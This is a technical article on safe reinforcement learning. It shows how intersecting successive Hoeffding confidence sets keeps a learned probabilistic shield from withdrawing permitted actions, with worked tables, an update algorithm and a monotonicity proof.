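# Nested confidence sets for shields that never withdraw a permitted action while the model is being learned

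## Shields computed from a model that is still being learned

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward. Some errors do serious damage, though. An agent that has never tried an action can't know that it ends in a crash, and a penalty in the reward teaches it this only after the crash. A shield is a filter between the agent and the environment that guards against such errors. It uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe enough in the current state, and allows the agent only those.

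*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes shields in advance from a safety specification and a coarse description of how the environment behaves. Within the limits set by the shield, the agent is free to pursue reward. Someone has to supply the description, however, and in most applications of reinforcement learning nobody has a full one. An alternative is to learn the model from data and recompute the shield as more data arrive. But the shield then changes whenever the model does, and it can forbid an action it previously allowed even though the environment has not changed. One remedy is to keep every bound that earlier data established, so that the successive sets of possible models are nested, each contained in the one before.

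### What goes into a shield

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state s and action a, a probability T(s, a, s′) of moving to each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a delivery drone steering north in a southwest wind. The drone reaches the cell to the north with probability p and drifts into the cell to the northeast, where there may be a building, with probability 1 − p.

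A safety specification states that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, and a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Every violation of such a requirement occurs after finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard usage and calls the run up to that point a bad prefix. A routine construction builds the specification into the model, so that the requirement becomes a set of unsafe states the agent has to avoid.

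Early shields ruled out violations altogether, a requirement that is often too strict in a random environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) instead considered the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps. They limited the horizon because the probability of some violation over an unlimited future is often one, whatever the agent does, and because the errors of a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

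With a known model and a horizon of h steps, the calculation runs backwards from the end. Write Vₖ(s) for the highest probability of staying safe over the next k steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 0 if s is unsafe, and V₀(s) is 1 if s is safe. For a safe state with k steps to go,

Qₖ(s, a) is the sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′), and Vₖ(s) is the maximum of Qₖ(s, a) over all actions a.

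Qₕ(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe after taking action a in state s. A threshold shield permits a in s if Qₕ(s, a) is at least 1 − θ, where θ is a fixed risk tolerance. The actions that meet this condition form the permitted set of s. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) uses this rule with default values of θ = 0.05 and a horizon of 100 steps.

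A fixed threshold can leave a state with no permitted action. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available, so that the safest always passes. Brorholt and colleagues keep the fixed threshold, but when no action meets it, their shield permits every action whose safety value is within a small margin κ of the best.

The threshold also does not cap the risk of a whole run, because it applies only to risk from the present state onward. Könighofer and colleagues give a case with four steps, at each of which action B causes disaster with probability 0.1 and action A is harmless, under a tolerance of 0.1. The shield permits B every time, because the agent could always play A from then on, but an agent that picks B four times in a row runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. Other shields do bound the risk of the whole run, such as that of Hamel-De le Court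 and colleagues, which passes a budget of remaining risk from state to state. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both guarantee such a bound and leave every safe policy unchanged. The 1 − θ of a threshold shield therefore describes what the agent can still achieve after an action, and a reckless agent may do worse.

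### Intervals instead of probabilities

Suppose now that T is unknown. The agent has taken action a in state s a total of n times, and m of these visits led to one particular next state. The fraction m/n estimates the transition probability, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how wrong it can be: for independent visits, the chance that m/n misses the true value by more than r is at most 2·exp(−2nr²). Setting this equal to a chosen error probability δ and solving for r gives the radius

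r = sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The interval from m/n − r to m/n + r then contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − δ. Halving the radius takes four times as many visits. The radius does not depend on m, so an outcome seen once in fifty visits gets the same radius as one seen in half of them, which makes the interval needlessly wide when the outcome of interest is a rare crash. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's interval for its simplicity and notes that other methods may give tighter ones.

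An interval MDP is an MDP in which each transition probability is given as an interval instead of a number. Together, the intervals define a transition confidence set, which contains all the transition probabilities that lie within them and sum to one for each state and action. Galesloot and colleagues build such a model from a fixed dataset. To make all the intervals hold simultaneously, they divide δ by the number of transitions before computing each radius. The radius grows slowly with the number of transitions because δ sits inside a logarithm. With a thousand transitions and an overall δ of 0.1, it grows by a factor of about 1.8. Both Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and lacks only their probabilities.

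An interval MDP allows many possible models, and a cautious shield judges each action by the least favourable one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe this as a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks probabilities from the allowed sets. The worst-case safety value is the highest probability of staying safe that the agent can guarantee against this adversary. The same backward recursion as before computes this value, except that in each Qₖ(s, a) the adversary first chooses the distribution within the intervals that makes the sum smallest.

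For example, an action might have three possible outcomes: a secure state with safety value 1, a more exposed state with value 0.9, and a crash with value 0. Their estimated probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, each give or take 0.05, so the action's estimated value is 0.75 + 0.18 = 0.93. The adversary raises the probability of a crash to 0.10 and lowers that of the secure state to 0.70 to compensate, reducing the value to 0.88. With θ = 0.10, a shield built on the estimates permits the action, but one built on the worst case forbids it.

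If the true model lies in the confidence set, the worst-case safety value over the set is a lower bound on the true safety value, so any action whose worst-case value meets the threshold also meets it under the true model. Galesloot and colleagues prove that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee covers only the actions the shield permits. A worst-case shield may also forbid many harmless actions, and with little data it will forbid almost everything.

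### Acting, counting and recomputing

Galesloot and colleagues compute their shield once, from data that someone else has collected. Brorholt and colleagues recompute theirs during learning. Their agent starts with an empty table of counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. It acts in episodes, and after each step it adds one to the matching count and adjusts its policy to the reward it has just received. At a fixed interval, by default every 1,000 episodes, the program performs an update, in which it re-estimates the confidence intervals from the counts and recomputes the shield. The first shield uses no data and is as conservative as the method allows. As the counts grow, the confidence intervals narrow and the shield can permit more actions.

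A worst-case shield forbids untried actions just as it forbids actions the data have shown to be dangerous, so an agent that always obeys the shield never tries them. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield with probability 0.05 at each step and pick a random action from the full list, including forbidden ones. When they confined these random steps to permitted actions, the agent generally stopped exploring new actions once the shield had found a single acceptable route. This kept it from finding better routes in their antlion environment, where an ant has to get around a predator, and in their gravity environment, where the agent collects checkpoints near a gravity well. Allowing forbidden actions in the random steps means that the shield no longer covers every step of training.

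### One action across three updates

In this example, an action crashes with true probability 0.04 and otherwise leads to a perfectly safe state. The designer tolerates a crash probability of up to θ = 0.10 and sets δ = 0.05. Since a crash is the only risk, the worst-case safety value is one minus the upper end of the crash interval, and the shield permits the action exactly when that upper end is at most 0.10. Updates occur after 400, 500 and 800 visits.

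| Visits | Crashes | Estimate | Radius | Upper bound | Worst-case safety value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.902 | permitted |
| 500 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.101 | 0.899 | forbidden |
| 800 | 32 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.912 | permitted |

All three intervals contain the true value of 0.04. (Their lower ends would be negative, so each interval starts at zero.) The environment did not change either, yet the shield permitted the action, withdrew it and then permitted it again. Between the first two updates, the agent crashed eight times in a hundred visits, where four would be typical. A run this bad occurs about one time in twenty. The estimate rose by 0.010 while the radius shrank by only 0.007, so the upper bound went up. With one crash fewer, the action would have stayed permitted, since 19 crashes in 500 visits give a bound of 0.099.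 The permission at 400 visits was also partly due to luck. If the estimate had been exactly 0.04 throughout, the bound would have fallen to 0.10 only after 513 visits.

The raw set is the confidence set that the program computes at one update without regard to earlier ones. Here the raw set for the crash probability grew from [0, 0.098] after 400 visits to [0, 0.101] after 500, despite the additional data. Hoeffding's inequality allows this because the interval's radius shrinks steadily, but its centre can move in either direction.

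Changing the shield during learning also changes the learner's problem, because the available actions are part of that problem. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms which converge on an ordinary MDP also converge under a shield, as long as the shield's restrictions "do not change over time". Brorholt and colleagues saw reward drop at the first update in three of their five test environments and recover later as the policy adapted to what they call "effectively" a "different environment". This is decent evidence that changing a shield can lower reward, but weaker evidence about withdrawn permissions in particular, because the experiments do not separate the effects of removing actions from those of adding them, and the default runs updated intervals with a heuristic that has no finite-sample guarantee. The results for update frequency were also mixed. Frequent updates went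 with much lower final reward in the antlion and gravity environments, but with higher reward in a third, where the agent looks for goals among sinkholes.

An update to the shield can also leave an agent stranded. The agent may enter a state because a sufficiently safe action is available there, and the update may then remove that action. Under the new shield, the agent should never have entered that state. If no other action is permitted there, the shield has to use a fallback provided by its designer. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking, landing, or taking the safest action still available. The danger is greatest for systems that update the shield while running, unlike the loop of Brorholt and colleagues, which recomputes it only between episodes, when the agent is about to restart from the initial state.

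Regaining a permission is also slow. The action was forbidden during the 300 visits between the last two updates in the table, so those visits could come only from random steps outside the shield. If the agent takes random steps at a rate of 0.05 and has four actions to choose from, it tries this one about once in every 80 times it passes through the state, so 300 visits would take about 24,000 passes. Without random steps outside the shield, the count would stay at 500 and the action would never be permitted again.

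The action met the tolerance from the start, and the interval at 400 visits had already put its crash probability at 0.098 or less. If that interval and the one at 500 visits both contain the true probability, then so does their overlap, [0, 0.098]. The proposed method therefore intersects the sets. At each update, it keeps only the transition probabilities that lie in every raw set so far and computes the shield from those.

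The tighter bound from the first 400 visits can be kept after 500, even though the newer interval uses all the data, because a looser bound does not contradict a tighter one. Intersecting the intervals does require them all to be correct at once, which is a stronger condition than 95 per cent confidence in each one separately. If they are, the upper bound stays at 0.098 after the unlucky hundred visits, and the agent keeps the action.

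## How successive confidence sets are intersected

For the action in the table above, intersecting two intervals meant keeping the smaller upper bound. Intersection takes a few more steps for most actions, because they have several possible next states, or successors, whose probabilities must sum to one. The set that remains after each update is called the running intersection.

To compute it, the program doesn't have to store the earlier raw sets. For each successor i of a given state and action, it stores a lower bound Lᵢ and an upper bound Uᵢ, which start at 0 and 1. An update then goes as follows:

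1. Compute the raw interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] of each successor from the data.
2. Replace Lᵢ by the larger of Lᵢ and lᵢ, and Uᵢ by the smaller of Uᵢ and uᵢ.
3. Check that some distribution fits the bounds: each Lᵢ is at most Uᵢ, the lower bounds sum to at most 1, and the upper bounds sum to at least 1. If the check fails, the intersection is empty and the program needs a fallback.
4. Tighten each bound using the others. Raise Lᵢ to 1 minus the sum of the other upper bounds if that is larger, and lower Uᵢ to 1 minus the sum of the other lower bounds if that is smaller.
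5. Recompute the worst-case safety values and the shield from the new bounds.

The sums in the third step matter because every interval can be non-empty while no distribution fits them all. For example, if an action has three successors, each with the interval [0.1, 0.3], their probabilities can add up to at most 0.9. Non-empty intervals always admit a distribution when their lower bounds sum to at most 1 and their upper bounds sum to at least 1, because one can set every probability to its lower bound and raise them one after another, within their intervals, until the total reaches 1. Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use the same condition to show that their learned intervals always admit a distribution.

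A raw set built around the observed frequencies always passes this check, because the frequencies sum to one and lie inside it, but an intersection of raw sets can fail. Suppose three updates, each using its own batch of data, estimate the probabilities of three successors as (0.20, 0.40, 0.40), (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), with a margin of 0.12 on each probability. Any two of these sets have distributions in common. Intersecting all three leaves each successor the interval [0.28, 0.32], and the upper bounds sum to only 0.96, so no distribution lies in all three sets.

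### A worked update

This example reuses the three earlier outcomes: a secure state with safety value 1, an exposed state with value 0.9, and a crash with value 0. Their estimated probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 at the first update, each ±0.05, and 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 at the second, each ±0.04. Real estimates would rarely move this far between updates, but the effect of the tightening would be hard to see with smaller changes.

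| Successor | Raw interval, update 1 | Raw interval, update 2 | Intersection | After tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | [0.65, 0.75] | [0.72, 0.80] | [0.72, 0.75] | [0.72, 0.75] |
| Exposed | [0.20, 0.30] | [0.15, 0.23] | [0.20, 0.23] | [0.20, 0.23] |
| Crash | [0.00, 0.10] | [0.01, 0.09] | [0.01, 0.09] | [0.02, 0.08] |

The secure and exposed states now have a combined probability of at least 0.92, so the probability of a crash is at most 0.08. Neither update alone gave a bound that low. One round of tightening is enough because, for every tightened bound, some distribution in the set gives that successor exactly that probability. Tightening removes no distributions, so it leaves the shield unchanged. It is useful when someone reads a single interval, for instance to report the crash probability or to decide whether an action needs more data.

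To find the worst case, the program begins with every successor at its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the successor with the lowest safety value. In the intersection, the lower bounds before tightening sum to 0.93. The remaining 0.07 all goes to the crash, raising its probability to 0.08. The worst-case safety value is then 0.72 + 0.20 · 0.9 = 0.900. The same procedure gives 0.875 for the first raw set and 0.891 for the second, so the intersection gives a better bound than either update, even for a single action.

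The latest estimate, 0.76 for the secure state and 0.19 for the exposed one, lies outside the intersection, so code has to represent each interval by its two endpoints rather than as an estimate plus or minus a radius. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback* (2022) deals with the same issue in a different problem, where the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and an opponent sets the losses. Its transition sets are also nested, and its planning routine, extended value iteration, requires each constraint to be an interval, but not one centred on the estimate.

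Some methods of computing intervals do not suit this procedure, because successive intervals may not overlap. One is linearly updating intervals, a heuristic from Suilen and colleagues that Brorholt and colleagues use by default. It treats the current interval as if it were based on some number of earlier visits, and averages it with the new data. If the data conflict with the interval, the method assumes fewer earlier visits, so the interval moves further. Suppose an action has two successors, both with interval [0.4, 0.6] and the default strength of 5 to 10 earlier visits. If nine of the next ten visits lead to the first successor, its interval becomes [0.73, 0.80], which does not overlap the old one, so their intersection is empty.

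Suilen and colleagues do this deliberately, because they want a method that can recover from a bad estimate and follow an environment whose probabilities change. In their experiments with a sudden change, only their method found the best policy both before and after the change. But the method is a heuristic with no finite-sample guarantee, so there is no reason to think that the true probabilities lie in every interval. The raw sets have to come from a method that has such a guarantee, like Hoeffding's inequality.

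### Which shapes survive intersection

A set defined by one interval per successor is a box, restricted to probabilities that sum to one. The intersection of two boxes is another box, so storing the running intersection takes two numbers per transition regardless of the number of updates. The result is still an interval MDP, so the program that computes the shield doesn't need to change. In the loop of Brorholt and colleagues, the intersection would come between the estimator and PRISM, the model checker that calculates their safety values.

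Another common choice is the L1 ball, which contains every distribution within distance r of the estimate, measured by summing the absolute differences in probability over all successors. The worst case in a single ball is easy to find by moving up to r/2 of probability from the safest successors to the most dangerous one. But the intersection of two balls with different centres is generally not a ball. (With three successors, every L1 ball is also a box, so the intersection is a box too, but this is no longer true with four or more.) The program therefore has to store the centre and radius of every earlier ball, and finding the worst case becomes a linear program with more constraints after each update.

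Kullback–Leibler balls have the same problem. They limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts data from another. The worst case in one ball can be found by searching over a single number. An intersection of many balls is still convex, so standard solvers can handle it, but the search then involves one number for each ball.

These minimisations are repeated at every step of the recursion over time, so the computation adds up. A shield with 2,000 states (the size of the gravity environment of Brorholt and colleagues), four actions per state and a horizon of 100 steps has to solve 800,000 of them at every update. With boxes, each minimisation requires sorting a short list. Galesloot and colleagues choose boxes over L1 balls for this reason, even without intersecting any sets. They point out that SPIBB, a method for improving a policy from a fixed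 dataset, uses an L1 ball to state its guarantee but never constructs it. A shield, however, has to find the worst case explicitly.

Boxes can be looser than L1 balls, though. If ten successors of an action are unsafe, the adversary can raise the probability of all ten at once, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1, whereas an L1 ball limits the combined shift. Merging all unsafe states into one before estimating the probabilities avoids this loss, and is harmless because they all have safety value 0. A designer who still wants to use balls can enclose each one in a box and intersect the boxes, which loses some precision but keeps storage fixed.

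Another way to save storage is to keep only some of the earlier sets. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (Wang, 2026) does this in an algorithm that has no shield but needs nested sets to steer its exploration. The algorithm retains a confidence region only when the visit count reaches a power of two, and intersects the retained regions, which number only about 20 after a million visits. The sets stay nested as long as the program uses only the retained regions. If it also used the newest raw set at each update and then discarded it, a bound could loosen again.

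### Successors that have not appeared yet

So far, we have assumed that every action comes with a complete list of successors. The methods of Brorholt et al., Galesloot et al. and Suilen et al. use such a list too. They also keep every lower bound slightly above zero, so no listed transition can vanish from the model.

Unless the possible successors are listed in advance, data can't provide a complete list. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute their intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution and gives much tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality for rare outcomes. If a successor has not appeared in 500 visits, its upper bound at an error probability of 0.05 is about 0.007, compared with 0.061 from Hoeffding. More visits lower the bound, but it never reaches zero, so, as they remark, the method cannot prove that a transition is absent.

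The usual solution is to assume that every transition that exists has probability at least p_min. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the successors seen so far sum to more than 1 − p_min, too little probability is left for another successor, so the list is complete at the stated confidence. For an action that has led to the same state every time, with p_min = 0.01 and an error probability of 0.05, the lower bound passes 0.99 after 368 visits. With p_min = 0.001, it takes about 3,700 visits to pass 0.999.

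The actual requirement is higher than 368 visits, because the error probability has to cover every transition that might exist. When the graph is unknown, this means every pair of states under every action, which gives 640,000 possible transitions for 400 states and four actions. Dividing 0.05 among them raises the requirement to about 1,700 visits. In the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the version that had to learn the graph needed a minimum number of samples from every state and action before it could build a shield.

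The running intersection makes mistakes about missing successors more serious. A program may store intervals only for transitions it has seen and treat all others as having probability zero. If it recomputes its set from scratch at each update, this error lasts only until the first crash, which then gets an interval. With intersection, the zero from the first update stays in force, and no later crash can enter the model. Every unseen successor therefore needs an explicit interval from 0 to some upper bound.

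Setting p_min too high causes a similar error. If the true crash probability is 0.002 and the designer set p_min to 0.01, the program may declare the list complete before it has seen a crash, and the intersection preserves that conclusion.

Wang's algorithm needs neither the list nor p_min. It stores one cap on the combined probability of the successors an action has not yet produced, and at later regions it keeps the smallest cap for each group of unseen successors. A group can only shrink as new successors appear, so with S states there are at most S + 1 groups to store for each state and action. A shield could use the same method, but it would have to assume that any unseen successor may be the worst state in the model and add the full cap to the action's risk. With a cap of 0.007 and θ = 0.10, that is usually acceptable. Over 100 steps with the same cap at every step, it is not, because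 the chance of at least one unseen transition could be as high as 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 0.50.

### Sets, values or permissions

Methods other than intersecting the sets can stop a shield from withdrawing actions. The program could recompute everything from the newest raw set and keep, for each state and action, the highest worst-case safety value that any update has produced. Or it could ignore the values and never revoke an action that an earlier shield permitted.

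With a fixed threshold, storing each action's highest value so far permits the same actions as storing whether any update has permitted it, provided the program only compares the stored values with the threshold and doesn't feed them back into the recursion. The highest value is at least 1 − θ exactly when some update gave a value of at least 1 − θ, and that update's shield permitted the action. Storing values takes one number per action instead of one bit, which is useful only if the designer may want to change θ later.

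Intersecting the confidence sets can permit more actions than using any one of them, because the intersection keeps the tightest bounds from different updates. Suppose an agent has to take two steps in a row, each of which either causes a crash or leads on safely. If the crash probabilities are at most x and y, the total risk is at most 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The shield permits the first step if this bound does not exceed the tolerance, θ = 0.10.

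| Basis for the decision | Bound on first risk | Bound on second risk | Bound on total risk | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 alone | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.118 | forbidden |
| Update 2 alone | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.108 | forbidden |
| Best value so far | – | – | 0.108 | forbidden |
| Intersection | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.049 | permitted |

Neither update permits the first step, so a rule against revoking permitted actions has no effect. The best value so far comes from the second update, and it still exceeds the tolerance. The intersection uses the first risk from update 1 and the second risk from update 2, which reduces the total to less than half of what either update gave.

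Feeding the stored values back into the recursion can recover part of this gain. The program would keep the best value for each state and number of remaining steps, and use it when evaluating the step before. This doesn't help in the example, because at update 2 the second step already has its best bound of 0.03, but the program combines it with the current bound of 0.08 on the first step, and the total is again 0.108. If the two updates had come in the opposite order, the program would have combined the stored bound of 0.03 with the new bound of 0.02, and the total would have been 0.049. Unlike the intersection, this method gives a result that depends on the order in which the data arrive.

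A program that pools all its data would gain less from intersection than the table suggests. With Hoeffding's inequality and a fixed error probability, an upper bound of 0.02 implies a radius of at most 0.02, and the radius only shrinks as visits accumulate. A later interval ending at 0.08 would have to start at 0.04 or above, so the two intervals could not both be correct. Bounds like these can come from separate batches of data, for example if one batch contains many visits to the first step and few to the second, and the next batch contains the reverse. If none of these visits ended in a crash, pooling the batches would give a total of about 0.048, so the intersection only recovers the precision lost by keeping the batches separate.

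For pooled data, more realistic bounds would be 0.048 and 0.056 at one update and 0.051 and 0.053 at the next. The total risk is 0.101 under either update alone and 0.098 under their intersection. The first step again becomes permitted only through the intersection, but the difference is small and matters only for actions close to the threshold. The difference can grow over a long horizon because many steps each add a little.

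The simpler methods need the same statistical guarantee as the intersection, which is that every raw set contains the true probabilities. A permission granted at the third update is sound if the third raw set contains them, so a shield that keeps permissions from every update relies on every raw set. The simpler methods take less programming, because a rule against revoking permissions can be wrapped around any existing shield without access to its model.

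The shields of Heck and colleagues also grow at the level of permissions. They are built offline, bound the risk of a whole run, and become increasingly permissive as they converge to saturation, the point at which permitting any further policy would break the guarantee. Because all permitted policies share one risk budget, a shield may be able to allow one of two policies but not both, and an MDP generally has many saturated shields. In a threshold shield, permitting one action doesn't restrict which others can be permitted.

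Intersecting the sets also exposes conflicts in the data. Suppose the action with the upper bound of 0.098 after 400 visits has a raw interval of [0.11, 0.15] after several thousand more. The intersection is then empty, so the two intervals cannot both be right, and the check in the third step fails. By contrast, a rule against revoking would keep the action permitted without warning, even though the newest data put its crash probability above the tolerance.

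## Why permitted sets grow, and for which shields

A rule against revoking permissions makes the permitted sets grow by definition. A program that intersects confidence sets doesn't use its earlier permissions, so the growth has to follow from the confidence sets themselves. It does for a threshold shield, and the proof is short. Shields that compare actions with each other, or make them share an allowance of risk, can withdraw an action even after an update that improves every safety bound.

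### The proof for a fixed horizon

Let C(s, a) be the set of distributions in the running intersection for action a in state s at one update, and D(s, a) the set at the next. Since the sets are nested, D(s, a) lies inside C(s, a). Write Qₖ(s, a; C) and Vₖ(s; C) for the worst-case safety values under C with k steps to go, and likewise for D. The claim is that no value under D is lower than the corresponding value under C.

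An update can leave the adversary fewer distributions to choose from, and it can change the safety values of the successors. In the earlier example with a secure state, an exposed state and a crash, the worst-case value rose from 0.875 for the first raw set to 0.900 for the intersection. It could not have fallen, because the minimum over a subset is never lower than the minimum over the full set. If the same update also raises the value of the exposed state from 0.90 to 0.95, the worst case becomes 0.72 + 0.20 · 0.95 = 0.910. Raising a successor's value can't lower the sum, because no probability is negative.

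The proof repeats this argument at every step of the recursion. With no steps left, both sets give the same values: 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones. Now suppose that Vₖ₋₁(t; D) ≥ Vₖ₋₁(t; C) for every state t, and take any distribution P in D(s, a), where s is a safe state. Then

Σ P(t) · Vₖ₋₁(t; D) ≥ Σ P(t) · Vₖ₋₁(t; C) ≥ Qₖ(s, a; C),

where the sums run over all states t. The left inequality holds by assumption. The right one holds because P also lies in C(s, a), and Qₖ(s, a; C) is the smallest sum that any distribution in C(s, a) gives. This is true of every P in D(s, a), including the one the adversary picks, so Qₖ(s, a; D) ≥ Qₖ(s, a; C). Taking the maximum over actions preserves the order, which gives Vₖ(s; D) ≥ Vₖ(s; C) and completes the step from k − 1 to k.

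If the old value for the full horizon was at least 1 − θ, the new value is too, so a threshold shield still permits the action.

The same conclusion follows without the recursion. Each policy has a lowest safety probability over all the models in the set, and the worst-case safety value is the highest of these over all policies. Removing models can't reduce any policy's lowest probability, so it can't reduce the worst-case safety value. This argument also covers sets in which one unknown quantity, such as wind strength, determines the probabilities in many states.

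Through the recursion, a single bad estimate can affect many states. Suppose ten states each have an action leading straight to a narrow bridge, which is the only danger. The bound on the bridge's crash probability is 0.049, and θ = 0.05. If an unlucky batch of data raises the raw bound to 0.051, a shield built on the latest raw set withdraws the action in all ten states, although nothing new has happened in any of them. The running intersection keeps the bound at 0.049, so the action stays permitted in all ten.

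Growth also limits how many times the shield can change. With 400 states and four actions, the permitted sets can change at most 1,600 times, once for each state-action pair, however long training lasts. After the last change the learner faces fixed restrictions, which is the condition that Könighofer and colleagues set for the usual convergence results. The new shield allows every policy the old one allowed, so the best reward available under the shield can't fall, although the learner may need time to use the new actions. If a system updates its shield while running, the update can't remove the action that made it acceptable to enter the present state.

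### Unlimited horizons

For an unlimited horizon, the worst-case safety value is the limit of Vₖ(s; C) as k grows. The limit exists because staying safe for longer is never easier, so the values never rise with k. The value under D is at least the value under C at every k, and so also in the limit, which means permitted sets grow here as well. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues work with the probability of a violation instead. The least fixed point of their recursion, the smallest set of risk values that one further step leaves unchanged, is one minus this limit.

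In practice, the permitted set can grow only a little when the horizon is unlimited. Suppose an agent has to remain in a state where each step causes a crash with probability at most 0.001. Its worst-case chance of staying safe is 0.905 over 100 steps. Over an unlimited future it is zero, as it would be for any positive bound, and no finite amount of data can lower the bound to exactly zero. An unlimited-horizon shield can therefore permit an action only if the agent is then likely enough to reach states from which it can certainly avoid a crash. Only the known graph of the model can establish that such states exist.

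Stopping the recursion too early can also overstate safety. A common rule is to stop when the values barely change from one step to the next. If the crash probability can be as high as 0.0001 at every step and the program stops at changes below 0.001, it stops after one step and reports a safety value of 0.9999, where the correct value is zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by requiring an inductive bound on the risk, which assigns each state s a number β(s), equal to 1 in unsafe states, such that applying the recursion once more doesn't raise any of the numbers. Any such β is at least as high as the true worst-case risk. The false answer implies a risk of 0.0001, which fails this test because applying the recursion again raises it to about 0.0002.

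### Growth without correct data

The proof needs only that D lies inside C and that neither is empty. It does not use the true transition probabilities, so the permitted sets grow even if the data are wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor misses three crashes in four, and an action with a true crash probability of 0.12 appears to crash 12 times in 400 visits. The upper bound is 0.098, as in the table in the first section, and a shield with θ = 0.10 permits the action. If someone repairs the sensor and the program discards the old data, an ordinary shield will forbid the action again, based on the later raw sets. The running intersection keeps the bound of 0.098 for as long as it stays non-empty.

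Growth in the permitted set does not guarantee that the permissions are justified. An action is truly permitted if a threshold shield using the true probabilities T would permit it. As with any worst-case shield, every action permitted using C is truly permitted if T lies in C. If T lies outside C, this guarantee fails at the current update and all later ones, because the running intersection never regains a distribution it has excluded.

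So when the intersection contains T at every update, the permitted sets grow but never include an action that would not be permitted under T. If the intersection also shrinks towards T, the worst-case values over a finite horizon rise towards the true values, and the shield eventually permits every action whose true value is above 1 − θ. The shield may never permit an action whose true value is exactly 1 − θ, because the action's worst-case value can approach the threshold without reaching it.

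### What has to stay fixed

The proof assumes that only the confidence sets change between successive updates. Its guarantee can fail if the program also changes the states, for instance by splitting one state into two. A crash probability of 0.04 may be the average of 0.01 in one place and 0.12 in another, and once the model separates them, a shield with θ = 0.10 has to forbid the action in the second place. Removing an action from the model, say because a brake has failed, lowers the value of every state that relied on it. Adding an action does no harm, since a maximum over more actions is never lower.

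Changing the safety specification has a similar effect. Declaring more states unsafe or lengthening the horizon lowers values, and declaring fewer states unsafe raises them. With a crash probability of 0.001 per step, the value is 0.951 over 50 steps and 0.905 over 100, so a shield with θ = 0.05 permits an action at the shorter horizon and forbids it at the longer one. In an environment from Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chooses between two roads of 100 steps, one of which has a small risk at every step. Their trained agents took the risky road with horizons of up to 75 steps and the safe road with a horizon of 100.

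The designer may raise the risk tolerance θ during training without withdrawing any permitted action, but can't lower it again. Jansen and colleagues propose using their own tolerance parameter to loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress on its task, and restoring the old setting as soon as progress resumes. Restoring it withdraws the extra actions even if the model has not changed.

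Finally, the computed values must keep the same order as the exact values. Over 100 steps, rounding errors are tiny, but they can matter if a value lies almost exactly on the threshold. Over an unlimited horizon, a program that stops at a tolerance may run for different numbers of iterations at different updates. Suppose the true worst-case value rises from 0.8996 to 0.8997, but the program stops early at the first update and reports 0.9004, then runs longer at the second and reports 0.8998. With θ = 0.10, the shield wrongly permits the action at the first update and withdraws it at the second. Computing guaranteed lower bounds and keeping the highest one found for each action prevents both the wrong permission and the withdrawal.

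Under these conditions, a threshold shield built on nested sets should never withdraw a permitted action. The program can therefore compare each new shield with the last one, and if any permission has disappeared, there is an error in the code, the numerics or the configuration.

### Shields that compare actions with each other

The proof applies to each action separately, so it does not cover shields in which permission for one action depends on the values of the others. This happens in the shield of Brorholt and colleagues when no action in a state meets the threshold. In that case, the shield permits every action whose value is within κ of the safest action's. The shield of Jansen and colleagues always compares actions. It permits an action if δ times its risk is at most the risk of the safest action, where δ is a factor between 0 and 1, not an error probability. With δ = 0.5, a permitted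 action may be up to twice as risky as the safest.

The table shows both rules applied to the worst-case safety values of actions A and B, which both rise at every update. The fallback uses θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, and the comparison of risks uses δ = 0.5.

| Rule | Old values of A and B | Permitted | New values of A and B | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback, then threshold | 0.900 and 0.895 | A and B | 0.960 and 0.920 | A |
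| Fallback both times | 0.900 and 0.895 | A and B | 0.930 and 0.910 | A |
| At most twice the lowest risk | 0.900 and 0.820 | A and B | 0.960 and 0.880 | A |

When A reaches 0.960, it meets the threshold of 0.95, so the fallback no longer applies and B loses its permission. This is probably what the designer wants, since the shield permitted B only because it had to permit something. If A and B both stay below the threshold, B can still lose its permission because A has improved faster.

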